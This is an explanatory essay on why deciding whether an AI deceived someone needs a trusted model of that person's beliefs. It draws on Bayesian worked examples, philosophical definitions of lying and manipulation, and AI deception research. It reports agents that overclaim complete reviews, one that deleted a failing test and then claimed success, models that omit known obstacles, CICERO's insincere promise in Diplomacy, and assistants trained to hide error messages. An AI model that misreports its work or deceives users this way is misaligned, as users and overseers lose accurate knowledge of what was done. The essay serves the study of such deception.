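# Why defining AI deception of people requires a trusted model of human beliefs

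## Why a transcript cannot show whether someone was deceived

An AI system deceives a person, roughly, when it causes them to hold a false belief, though definitions differ on what else is required. Deception has become a more pressing concern with the spread of agents, which are language models that work on a computer for long stretches, running commands and editing files, and then write their user a report. Users seldom watch the work, so most of what they know about it comes from the report. A developer could reassure them with a non-deception guarantee, which is a proved or tested claim that the system will not leave people with false beliefs beyond a stated limit. Deception was one of two main concerns in the internal tests that led OpenAI to shelve the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

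The easiest things to guarantee are bit-level observables, which are facts an auditor can read off a system's recorded inputs and outputs, such as a transcript or a log of commands. For example, an auditor can check the record to see whether an agent opened a certain file. But the record doesn't contain the beliefs of the target (the person whose beliefs a message may affect), so the auditor can't read off whether the agent's report left the target with a false belief. This limit is easiest to see when every word of the report is true.

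### One message, two readers

A programmer asks an assistant to check a software module that comes with 40 tests. The module is broken, but the programmer does not know this. The assistant runs 3 of the tests, all 3 pass, and it writes, "All the tests I ran passed," which matches the log.

The sentence's effect on a reader depends on the reader's credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The prior is the credence before the message arrives, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. Suppose the reader's prior that the module works is 0.5. Calculating the posterior with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, also requires two likelihoods, which are how probable the reader thinks this message would be if the module worked and if it were broken.

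P(works | message) = P(message | works) × P(works) ÷ [P(message | works) × P(works) + P(message | broken) × P(broken)]

A trusting reader assumes that the assistant ran all 40 tests. They would then expect this message nearly always if the module works and hardly ever if it is broken, so the likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.05. The posterior probability that the module works is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.025), or 0.95.

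A wary reader assumes that the assistant picked tests it expected to pass. The message is then just as likely from a broken module as from a working one. Put both likelihoods at 0.9 and the posterior is 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or 0.5, exactly where this reader began. (Any other pair of equal numbers gives the same result, because only the ratio matters.)

The trusting reader's credence in a falsehood has risen from 0.5 to 0.95, while the wary reader's has not changed. The transcript is the same in both cases. An auditor with the complete log can establish that the assistant ran 3 of 40 tests and that its sentence was literally true, but cannot tell which of the two people was reading. The programmer's next message may offer a clue. If it is "great, ship it", she probably believed that the module works, but she may instead have a deadline and no longer care whether it does. To infer her beliefs from her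 words, the auditor needs a theory of how her beliefs affect what she says.

Philosophers use the word "palter" for a truthful answer meant to mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The same words would deceive John if he took them as an indirect "no", but would lead him to the right conclusion if he had learned that Mary changes the subject when the answer is "yes".

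### The missing input

The log does not contain a human model, which is a rule that predicts what a person will believe after receiving a message in a given situation. In the example, the model consisted of the prior, the pair of likelihoods, and the assumption that people update their credences by Bayes' rule. Changing any of these can change whether the assistant is judged deceptive.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also separates what a person observes from what they come to believe. The paper analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system towards outputs that human evaluators prefer. The evaluator sees only some observations *o* of what the system did, which is a sequence of states *s*. The evaluator's resulting belief is written *B*(*s* | *o*), where *B* can be any probability distribution, and the paper's results hold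 whether or not it comes from Bayesian reasoning. The observations therefore do not determine the belief, so someone has to specify it separately.

Supplying a model of human beliefs adds a trusted component to the guarantee. In security engineering, a component is trusted if its failure breaks the guarantee, whether or not it deserves trust. Programs on an ordinary computer rely on the core of the operating system to keep their memory private from one another, so that core is trusted, however many bugs it has. The human model is trusted in the same sense. If a developer certifies the assistant's sentence with the wary reader's likelihoods, the proof can be flawless and a trusting programmer will still end up at 0.95. Every check built on the same model will still pass, so none of them will reveal the failure.

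Measurements that seem not to need a model of human beliefs can also depend on one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on twelve models five file-review jobs. Each set of files was small enough for the model to read in full. A file counted as touched if the agent's commands displayed at least one line unique to it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in a report that explicitly claimed a full review, 27.5% in a report that didn't mention the untouched files, and 19.6% in a report that admitted the review was incomplete.

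Checking explicit claims comes close to a pure bit-level test. The researchers compare each claim with the log and need no view about the agent's intentions, although they do use another language model to judge whether the wording amounts to a claim. But they also count silence about the gap as misleading, which assumes that a reader would take a report without caveats to describe a full review. That assumption is fair here, because the prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped the work, but it changes which model ranks as least misleading. If only explicit claims count, Grok-4.6 is the least misleading of the twelve models, at 9.8% of its incomplete runs. Counting silence as well raises Grok-4.6 to about 76%, and the least misleading model is then Claude Opus 5, at 59%, which was never silent about a gap.

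Their counts also show that a clean report is weak evidence of a full review. The agents touched every file in 32% of all runs, and in at most 37% of the runs whose reports admitted no gap. On seeing a clean report, a reader who knew only these rates would raise their credence in a full review from 0.32 to about 0.37, while a reader who took the report at its word would raise it nearly to 1.

Reports of this kind reach real users too, if less often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The log contradicts that report, so an auditor can learn a lot without asking who read it. If the agent had written only that all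 the remaining tests were converted, the auditor would again need to know whether the programmer reading the report was trusting or wary.

### Why the cryptographer's method does not carry over

Cryptographers can make security guarantees without modeling anyone's mind. A standard definition of secure encryption uses a game. An adversary chooses two messages of equal length, the system tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and the adversary sees the result and guesses which message it was. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient adversary, the chance of a right guess exceeds one half by no more than a negligible amount. "Efficient" means that the adversary's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the excess shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The guarantee still depends on assumptions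 about computing power and the hardness of certain mathematical problems, but it covers every efficient adversary, whatever their skill, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

Mistaken readers make it hard to define non-deception the way cryptographers define security, which would mean requiring that the system's messages never raise any reader's credence in a falsehood. A reader with wrong ideas about the assistant can draw a false conclusion from any message, and false beliefs are the harm the guarantee is meant to exclude. This problem doesn't arise in cryptography because an adversary with wrong ideas about a cipher guesses badly, so a scheme that is secure against the best adversary is also secure against confused ones.

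Suppose the assistant drops its careful wording and writes "The module is broken", which is true. A third reader believes the assistant habitually lies, and so expects this sentence with probability 0.95 if the module works and 0.05 if it is broken. Starting from a prior of 0.5, this reader assigns probability 0.95 to the module working, the same false belief that the trusting reader got from the evasive version. An outright lie, "The module works", would have given this reader a more accurate belief. If the reader expects that sentence with probability 0.05 if the module works and 0.95 if it is broken, the posterior probability that it works falls to 0.05.

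A double bluff is a true statement made in the hope that the hearer will disbelieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, reasoning that Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said so to make him think of Minsk. A well-meaning speaker can also tell a distrustful hearer something false so that the hearer ends up believing something true.

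Silence can also mislead, depending on what the reader expects. Suppose one reader expects the assistant to report trouble, and puts the probability of silence at 0.9 if the module works and 0.2 if it is broken. Silence raises this reader's probability that the module works from 0.5 to about 0.82. A second reader expects the assistant to advertise success and keep quiet about failure, so she reverses the two probabilities, and silence lowers hers from 0.5 to about 0.18. Silence therefore misleads the first reader if the module is broken and the second if it works. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant that installs software can redirect error messages to where the user never sees them. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If she is optimistic when the logs show no errors, training on her feedback teaches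 the assistant to hide them.

Institutions also attach meaning to silence. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand when the court questioned the panel. The court took this as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. The issue arose again in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the models' system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Such an omission misleads a user who assumes she would have been told of any obstacle.

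In all these cases, any message the assistant could send when the module is broken would move some conceivable reader towards believing that it works. The assistant has at least two possible messages, counting silence as one. A reader can be modelled as a prior probability, strictly between 0 and 1, that the module works, and two probability distributions over the messages, one for a working module and one for a broken module. For every message, some conceivable reader considers it more likely to be sent when the module works than when it is broken, so by Bayes' rule the message raises that reader's belief that the module works.

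Yet for any single reader, at least one message is safe, meaning it does not push them toward the wrong conclusion. If a reader thought every message was more likely to come from a working module than from a broken one, their probabilities for the messages given a working module would add up to more than those given a broken one. This is impossible, because both sets must add up to 1. The safe message varies from reader to reader, and the assistant cannot identify it without some model of the person.

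Evidence that the reader can check narrows the problem. The assistant could give the programmer a failing test to run herself. This would work very well with most programmers because they would run it, understand the output and believe what they saw, but those are three more facts about people. A reader who suspects the assistant of tampering with the test is in the same position as the one who expected lies.

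A guarantee that no reasonable reader will be deceived still requires a human model, because someone has to specify which likelihoods a reasonable reader may have. This model is looser, since it permits a set of rules instead of a single rule. The guarantee would still be worth having, and it seems right that it need not protect a reader who believes the opposite of whatever the assistant writes.

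Even a rough model of a reader's beliefs can help an assistant decide what to write. Suppose the assistant writes "I ran 3 of the 40 tests and those passed", and the reader thinks that it chose the 3 at random and that a broken module would fail 4 of the 40. The chance of passing all 3 tests is then (36 × 35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38), or about 0.72, for a broken module and 1 for a working one. The reader's credence that the module works rises from 0.5 to 0.58, whereas the vaguer sentence raised the trusting reader's credence to 0.95. Because the module is in fact broken, a guarantee that the assistant never raises credence in a falsehood would forbid even this report. A guarantee that allowed credence in a falsehood up to 0.6 would permit it, for readers who take in the "3 of the 40". A reader who skims past those words may still end up at 0.95.

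## What definitions of lying, deception and manipulation say about the target

An assistant's honest report can leave a programmer with a false belief. Whether the assistant has lied to her, deceived her or manipulated her depends on what those words mean, and philosophers disagree about all three. An auditor would usually need to find out the least about the programmer to establish lying and the most to establish manipulation.

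### Lying

James Mahon's survey of definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from a traditional one, that to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending them to believe it is true. These conditions all concern the speaker. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. The statement doesn't have to be false either. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery and the guards arrest him there, so the prisoner lied without deceiving them about where to look.

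An auditor checking an AI system for lies in this sense could study the system alone, because the user matters only through the system's expectations about her. For example, a servant who says "Madam is not at home" isn't lying, on the traditional definition, if he expects the visitor to understand that the visit is inconvenient. Studying the system is still difficult, because someone has to decide what it means for a language model to believe a statement or intend an effect.

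Many philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson's counterexample is a student who tells a dean that he did not cheat in an exam. The student knows that the dean is sure of his guilt but punishes only students who confess. He doesn't intend the dean to believe him, yet he seems to be lying. Without the intention to deceive, a definition needs another way to separate lies from jokes, irony and lines in a play, and the conditions proposed as replacements also refer to the hearer.

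Carson instead requires that the speaker warrant the statement, that is, guarantee explicitly or implicitly that it is true. He describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and know this about each other. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he guarantees nothing, so he isn't lying. The same sentence could be a lie if he said it to a newcomer who took such statements seriously. Whether it is a lie depends on what the two people understand about each other, which a transcript of the bargaining may not show.

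Jennifer Saul's version requires only that speakers take themselves to be in a context where they warrant what they say. Don Fallis similarly proposes in *What Is Lying* (2009) that a liar says something he believes to be false while believing that a norm against doing so is in effect. Both definitions depend on what the speaker believes about the conversation rather than on the conversation itself, which makes them easier to apply without considering the user. But under either definition, an AI system that wrongly thought its user was playing a game could tell her falsehoods she relied on without lying.

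These definitions also have problems when the hearer distrusts the speaker. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan had earlier proposed that a liar must believe the hearer is justified in taking him at his word. Carson objected that a notoriously dishonest person could then never lie to people he knows distrust him. Mahon points out that Carson's own definition seems to have the same result. This would be a loophole for AI systems, because showing users a notice not to rely on anything the assistant writes might cancel the warrant, and the same false reports would no longer count as lies.

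Andreas Stokke defines lying as saying something you believe to be false and proposing that it become common ground. Common ground is whatever everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. The student is lying by this definition because he wants himself and the dean to proceed as if he hadn't cheated, whatever the dean privately thinks. Among the definitions that don't require an intention to deceive, Stokke's is probably the easiest to check against a transcript, because people's proposals are mostly visible in what they say. But Mahon questions what counts as a proposal. Two party guests can discuss "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass holds something else. If joining in that pretence counts as proposing, then people can propose something for the common ground without asserting it. If it doesn't, the student may not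 be proposing anything either. An auditor faces the same problem when an assistant plays a character in a user's story, and must work out when the user thinks the story has stopped.

### Deception

"Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt to deceive someone counts as deception only if it works. Mahon's traditional definition of deception (D1) is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. If Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis, she has misled him without deceiving him. Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, would call even this deception.

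Even D1 requires that the target holds the false belief and that the message caused it. A transcript doesn't contain either fact, and the first assumes that she has a belief definite enough to be false.

Carson's revision, D2, no longer requires a deceiver to believe that the claim is false, as long as he does not believe that it is true. Suppose Michael has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. He has deceived her under D2 but not under D1. D2 would also cover an assistant that has not looked at the tests but deliberately convinces its user that they pass. Applying D2 requires the same facts about the target as applying D1.

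A further revision concerns how the belief comes about. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain so that Ben believes there are vampires in England, few people would call it deception. Mahon proposes that the deceiver must bring about evidence and the target must hold the false belief on the basis of that evidence. Under this condition, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove there are vampires and it convinces Ben, but not if he merely gets Ben to read someone else's book. To apply the condition, an auditor must know both that Ben believes in vampires and why he does.

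Chisholm and Feehan also count cases in which the deceiver's act stops the target from giving up a false belief, or makes the target less likely to give it up. Suppose the programmer already gives the module a 0.95 chance of working, because she wrote it herself, and then reads "All the tests I ran passed". If she is the trusting reader, with likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05, her credence rises to about 0.997, which is only about 0.05 higher than before she read the message. Suppose also that without the message there was an 80% chance that she would have run the tests herself, seen the failures and dropped to a credence of 0, and a 20% chance that she would have stayed at 0.95. Her credence would then have averaged 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19, so the message left her on average about 0.81 more confident in a falsehood than she would otherwise have been.

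The 80% is a prediction about what she would have done in a conversation that didn't take place, so no record of the actual conversation contains it. The result also depends on what the assistant would have done instead. If it would have said nothing, and she would have taken silence as good news, she would have skipped the tests anyway and the message made little difference. The message made a large difference if the assistant would otherwise have listed the failing tests.

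Chisholm and Feehan also include what they call negative deception, in which someone loses a true belief or never acquires it. An example is hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone doesn't read about an earthquake. Mahon is sceptical because ignorance is different from error. Someone can be unaware of the capital of Estonia without believing that it is Riga. The objection seems right as a matter of ordinary language, and it matters in practice because Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition covers letting someone remain ignorant, even unintentionally. Every summary leaves something out, so an assistant could avoid deceiving users under this definition only if it knew what each user hadn't yet learned and would have learned without the assistant.

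### Deceiving with the truth

Neither D1 nor D2 requires the deceiver to say anything false, or anything at all. Mahon's examples include packing a bag as though for a holiday and wearing a wedding ring when unmarried. A palter also counts as deception if it works.

In the joke about the train from Moscow, Pavel's answer "Pinsk" can deceive or inform Trofim, depending on how many steps ahead Trofim thinks. If Trofim trusts Pavel, he concludes that Pavel is going to Pinsk. If he takes Pavel for a liar, he concludes that Pavel is going to Minsk. If he thinks Pavel is counting on his distrust, he concludes Pinsk again, as he does in the joke. The second conclusion is the only false one if Pavel is going to Pinsk, and the only true one if he is going to Minsk. In either case, a human model that correctly predicted Trofim's distrust but missed one further step in his reasoning would be wrong about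 whether the answer deceived him.

### Manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them. On this definition, deception is one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is a way of influencing someone covertly.

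Applying this definition requires information about the target that even a perfect record of her beliefs about the module would not contain. An auditor would have to find out whether she noticed the influence and, if she didn't, how easily she could have. The answer varies from person to person. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because the placement works outside their awareness, but a customer who had read about the technique might notice it immediately.

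Some manipulation is not hidden. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent can see what the teenager is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that overt guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at concealment, but the teenager does not seem to be trying to hide anything. Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation reduces people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that showing that online technology reduces autonomy requires empirical testing. If so, applying a definition that includes a loss of autonomy would require evidence about real people.

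Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. In the simplest version, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Noggle objects that this excludes most ordinary manipulation, including guilt trips and emotional blackmail, where the target still thinks about what to do. A looser version counts any non-rational influence. That includes too much, because a graphic warning about smoking works partly through fear, and dressing well for an interview gives the employer little evidence of what the candidate is like day to day. If some appeals to emotion are rational, the definition needs a way to tell which ones, and that is close to the question it was meant to answer.

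On Massimo Renzo's more recent account, which avoids the word "bypass", a manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons and interferes with it, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Noggle replies that there are many notions of a reason. Suppose the assistant persuades the programmer to ship the broken module. Shipping it may be reasonable given what she knows, but given the facts she has a strong reason not to. Whether the assistant interfered with her response to reasons depends on which notion of a reason we use.

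Cohen (2017) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that deception gives a person false information but leaves their judgment working normally, whereas manipulation makes their judgment work badly. A company that colours its tranquillisers blue, knowing that people associate blue with calm, leads customers to believe falsely that its pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. The company has asserted nothing false, so Cohen classifies this as manipulation without deception. He treats information overload the same way, so an assistant that mentioned a failing test on page 30 of a needlessly long report, expecting the user to miss it, would be manipulating her but not deceiving her.

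Cohen's definition of deception requires a false message, but an auditor still needs a model of people to apply it. Cohen counts what a statement implies as part of the message, and he identifies the implication by what competent hearers would ordinarily take from the statement in context. "All the tests I ran passed" would therefore communicate a falsehood if competent programmers would take it to mean that all 40 tests had run. A model of a typical reader would be enough to identify that implication.

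The hearer must also take the false message to justify her belief. In one of Cohen's cases, A tells B something false and so implausible that B doesn't believe it at first. B then reasons that A would be running an unreasonable risk by saying it if it weren't true, and that A is not a risk-taker. B comes to believe it, as A had planned. Cohen classifies this as manipulation, because B's misjudgment of A produced the belief. If B had taken A at his word, it would have been deception. The message and B's final belief are the same in both versions, so a human model that returned only B's credence would give the same output for both.

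Some people will consider the first version deception, and a guarantee based on Cohen's definition would miss much that users care about. A user who ships broken software because the bad news was on page 30 is no better off than one who ships it because of a false sentence. Cohen argues that deception is always wrong to some degree, but that manipulation often isn't wrong, because ordinary social life is full of it.

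### Why a model of belief is not enough

Manipulation can occur without any false belief. Noggle mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The two statements give the same information, and both would leave patients with an accurate belief about the risk, so a test for false beliefs would not flag either one.

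An auditor would need two models of a patient to say that a surgeon who chose the first wording had manipulated her. One is the human model, extended to predict her choices as well as her beliefs. The other is a model of good reasoning, which predicts what she would have believed or chosen if she had reasoned well from her own information and aims. Consistency requires only that the wording make no difference. To tell which wording distorts the decision, the auditor must also know whether 80% of patients, 50%, or some other share would agree if they reasoned well, and that requires a view of how a patient ought to weigh a small chance of death against the benefits of surgery.

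Some defenders of such techniques argue that the surgeon has to mention one figure first, so choosing the order can't be manipulative. Noggle replies with the analogy of a crowded subway car, where Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to bump a rival job candidate out of the door.

Philosophers disagree about which standard of good reasoning to use when defining manipulation. Noggle (1996) defined it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator regards as ideal. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this an influencer-centred account. Under this account, the auditor doesn't have to decide how people should reason, but anyone who sincerely mistakes bad reasons for good ones doesn't count as manipulating. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which the auditor must then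 defend.

The standard could also come from the target. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that a platform could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and, after they have changed, whether they approve of the changes. They add that some of these wishes conflict with the platform's interests, and that it may be wrong to respect others.

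Testing can reveal errors in the human model by comparing its predictions with what people do. This doesn't work for the model of good reasoning, because that model describes how people should reason. If the surgeon's patients reason badly, that isn't evidence that the model is wrong.

Carroll and colleagues describe the possible definitions of manipulation by AI systems using four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition.

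A system has an incentive to influence its user if doing so would increase its reward in training. The researchers analyse this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through the user. For a recommender system, the path might run from the posts it shows, through the user's later moods or tastes, to her later clicks. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether posts change her tastes, so the graph contains a rough model of the human. An incentive also doesn't prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it.

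A system has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This condition mostly concerns the system's own model of the world. Leaving intent out would simplify the audit, but a system that once did something covert and harmful while trying random actions in training would then count as a manipulator.

Covertness is hard to establish even with users' help. They may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

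Judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. Carroll and colleagues reject her initial state as the baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better, for example by reading the news. For a recommender system, the alternative might be random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's system or no platform. Each gives a different answer, and none is obviously neutral. If the user would have become more politically polarised without the system, it is unclear whether keeping her moderate harms her. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then software that orders maths exercises to help students learn more would count as manipulative.

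Taken clause by clause, the definitions need the following facts about the target.

| Clause | Fact needed about the target | Could a transcript supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying: the speaker believes the statement is false | None | Not applicable; the missing fact is about the speaker |
| Lying: the speaker warrants the statement | Whether both parties understand that she may rely on it | Often, from the setting; not if private distrust cancels the warrant |
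| Lying: the speaker proposes the statement as common ground | Whether she takes the conversation to be serious | Usually |
| Deception: the target has a false belief | What she believes after the message | No; her replies are only evidence |
| Deception: the act caused the belief, kept it in place or prevented a true one | What she would otherwise have believed | No |
| Deception: the belief rests on the evidence or falsehood supplied | Her grounds for the belief | No, though she may state them |
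| Manipulation: the influence is hidden | Whether she noticed it, and could easily have done so | Only if she remarks on it |
| Manipulation: the influence undermines her reasoning | How she reasoned, and how she should have | No; this also needs a standard of good reasoning |
| Manipulation: the system has an incentive to influence her | How her responses affect its reward | No; this needs the training set-up and a human model |
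| Manipulation: the influence harms her | How she would have fared without it | No; this also needs a choice of baseline |

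## Definitions written for AI systems, and attempts to leave the target out

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all, a problem that rarely arises when defining deception by people. Many therefore define AI deception by what a system does and what effect it has. This makes the system easier to audit, but the effect is still on someone's beliefs or choices, so these definitions still need a model of that person. They differ in where they use this model and in how explicit they are about needing it.

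### Reading beliefs from behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) formalises Carson's definition, D2. A structural causal game is a graph, with probabilities attached, that shows which variables affect which others, including the players' decisions and payoffs. A player believes a proposition if they act as though they knew it was true and would have acted differently had they known it was false. A player intends an effect if they would have chosen differently had the effect been guaranteed whatever they chose. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

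In their main example, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then attacks or holds off. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding off against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

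In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only a signaller who retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. Since strong and weak signallers both defend, seeing a defence doesn't change the target's credence of 0.9 that the signaller is strong. On average, the target therefore gets 0.9 by holding off and would get only 0.1 by attacking.

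When the signaller is weak, all the definition's conditions for deception hold. The target holds off, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because if the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would do better to retreat and score 3. The signaller also defends whether it is strong or weak. Its behaviour doesn't respond to being strong, so by the definition it doesn't believe that it is strong.

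This verdict depends on what the target would have done with different information, which follows from the payoffs in the game but has to be predicted for a person. Suppose the programmer reads "All the tests I ran passed" and ships the module. On this definition, she believed that it worked only if she would have held it back had she learned it was broken. If she had a deadline and would have shipped it regardless, she had no such belief and the assistant did not deceive her, even if her credence that it worked rose to 0.95. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal beliefs, and that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure.

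Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned the definition into an automatic check that goes through every possible state of a small game and rejects deceptive policies. They describe the check as sound and complete, meaning it flags every deceptive policy and no others. But the check takes the target's policy as an input, and the researchers held that policy fixed at its equilibrium. If real targets behaved differently, the check would still pass the same policies.

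They also tried removing the signaller's influence on the target during training, so that it had no reason to deceive. This worked in the attack-or-defend game. In a second game, the signaller could score only by influencing which of three numbers the target bet on, so it learned neither honest nor deceptive signalling. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to deceive the programmer, but it would also have no reason to tell her which tests had failed.

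### Assuming a listener

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) measures deception by the listener's regret. In its example, a seller named Sam describes some features of a house to Luca, who then decides whether to view it.

Regret = Luca's expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − Luca's expected reward after hearing Sam

Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, neutral if it is zero, and altruistic if it is negative. To calculate the regret, a researcher has to specify Luca's prior, rewards, and beliefs about how Sam chooses what to say.

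Suppose shipping a working module is worth 1 to the programmer, shipping a broken one is worth -3, and holding it back is worth 0. She will ship if her credence that it works is above 0.75. The trusting reader starts at 0.5 and would have held the broken module back, but the sentence raises her credence to 0.95, so she ships it and her regret is 3. The wary reader stays at 0.5 and has no regret. A reader who started at 0.8 would have shipped the module anyway, so the sentence causes her no regret either. Abdulhai and colleagues also allow the reward to measure how accurate the listener's beliefs are. Under that version, the sentence would deceive this last reader if it raised her credence further.

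Whether a signal counts as deception also depends on the baseline. Compared with sending no signal, the weak signaller's bluff in the attack-or-defend game is neutral, because a target acting on its prior of 0.9 would have held off anyway and so has zero payoff regret. Ward and colleagues compare the bluff with an honest retreat instead, so they count it as deception.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a speaker could assume a "naïve" listener, who doesn't expect deception. This listener resembles the trusting reader. Designing for her would rule out many evasions, but it would not protect a reader who expects lies.

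In a test of the definition, 50 people rated how deceptive the speaker was in conversations about a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. A combination of regret about beliefs and regret about outcomes, with weights fitted by regression, correlated with the ratings at 0.70 for the house sale, 0.48 for the small talk and 0.37 for the consultation. The correlation was at most 0.34 for regret about outcomes alone and at most 0.19 for GPT-4's own ratings. The study gives some evidence that the formula matches how people use the word "deceptive". It doesn't show that the assumed listener forms the beliefs a real house buyer would, because the participants were judging conversations between other parties. The belief-misalignment metric, which has a language model play the listener, still needs a model of human beliefs, but the language model supplies it.

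*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition, the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. It doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, but it does require false beliefs in other people. One of the paper's examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. The messages show that the promise was insincere, or at least that it contradicted the plan, but we have to infer that the human playing England believed it.

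The word "systematic" in Park and colleagues' definition makes an auditor's job easier, because it is easier to establish how people usually respond to a message than how one person did. But an average can hide a minority of readers whom the message misleads badly. Park and colleagues wanted a definition for assessing risk across many kinds of system, and the average may be enough for that.

In a survey also titled *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) explicitly include the human model in the definition. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the signaller, the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief "under some bounded rationality or decision model", and that belief differs from the signaller's own. The survey leaves the choice of decision model open. With the payoffs above, shipping the module at a credence of 0.7 would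 be irrational, but it would be rational if the loss from shipping a broken module were only 1. An auditor could therefore reach either verdict by changing the loss assumed for the programmer.

The definition also depends on what the system believes, although Chen and colleagues say they avoid attributing intentions. The receiver's belief only has to differ from the signaller's and can be true, so Sartre's prisoner could qualify as a deceiver even though his lie turned out to be true. To separate deception from ordinary error, Chen and colleagues ask whether a false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, and whether it recurs in similar situations. They also ask whether controlled experiments show that the signal changes what receivers believe and do, which would require receivers or a model of them.

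### What the target would believe on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move its reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been given all the available relevant information and enough time to deliberate for a question of that difficulty. He defines manipulation the same way, but with choices in place of beliefs. The standard of good reasoning therefore comes from the reader herself rather than from an auditor.

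The conditions are semi-ideal because they fall short in four ways of the ideal ones that philosophers often imagine. The reader gets only the information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, rather than every relevant fact. She has been shown this information but may not have learned the right things from it, and she may deliberate badly. Her time and other resources are limited. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could create, or at least approximate, so that they could find out what people conclude instead of arguing about what would be rational.

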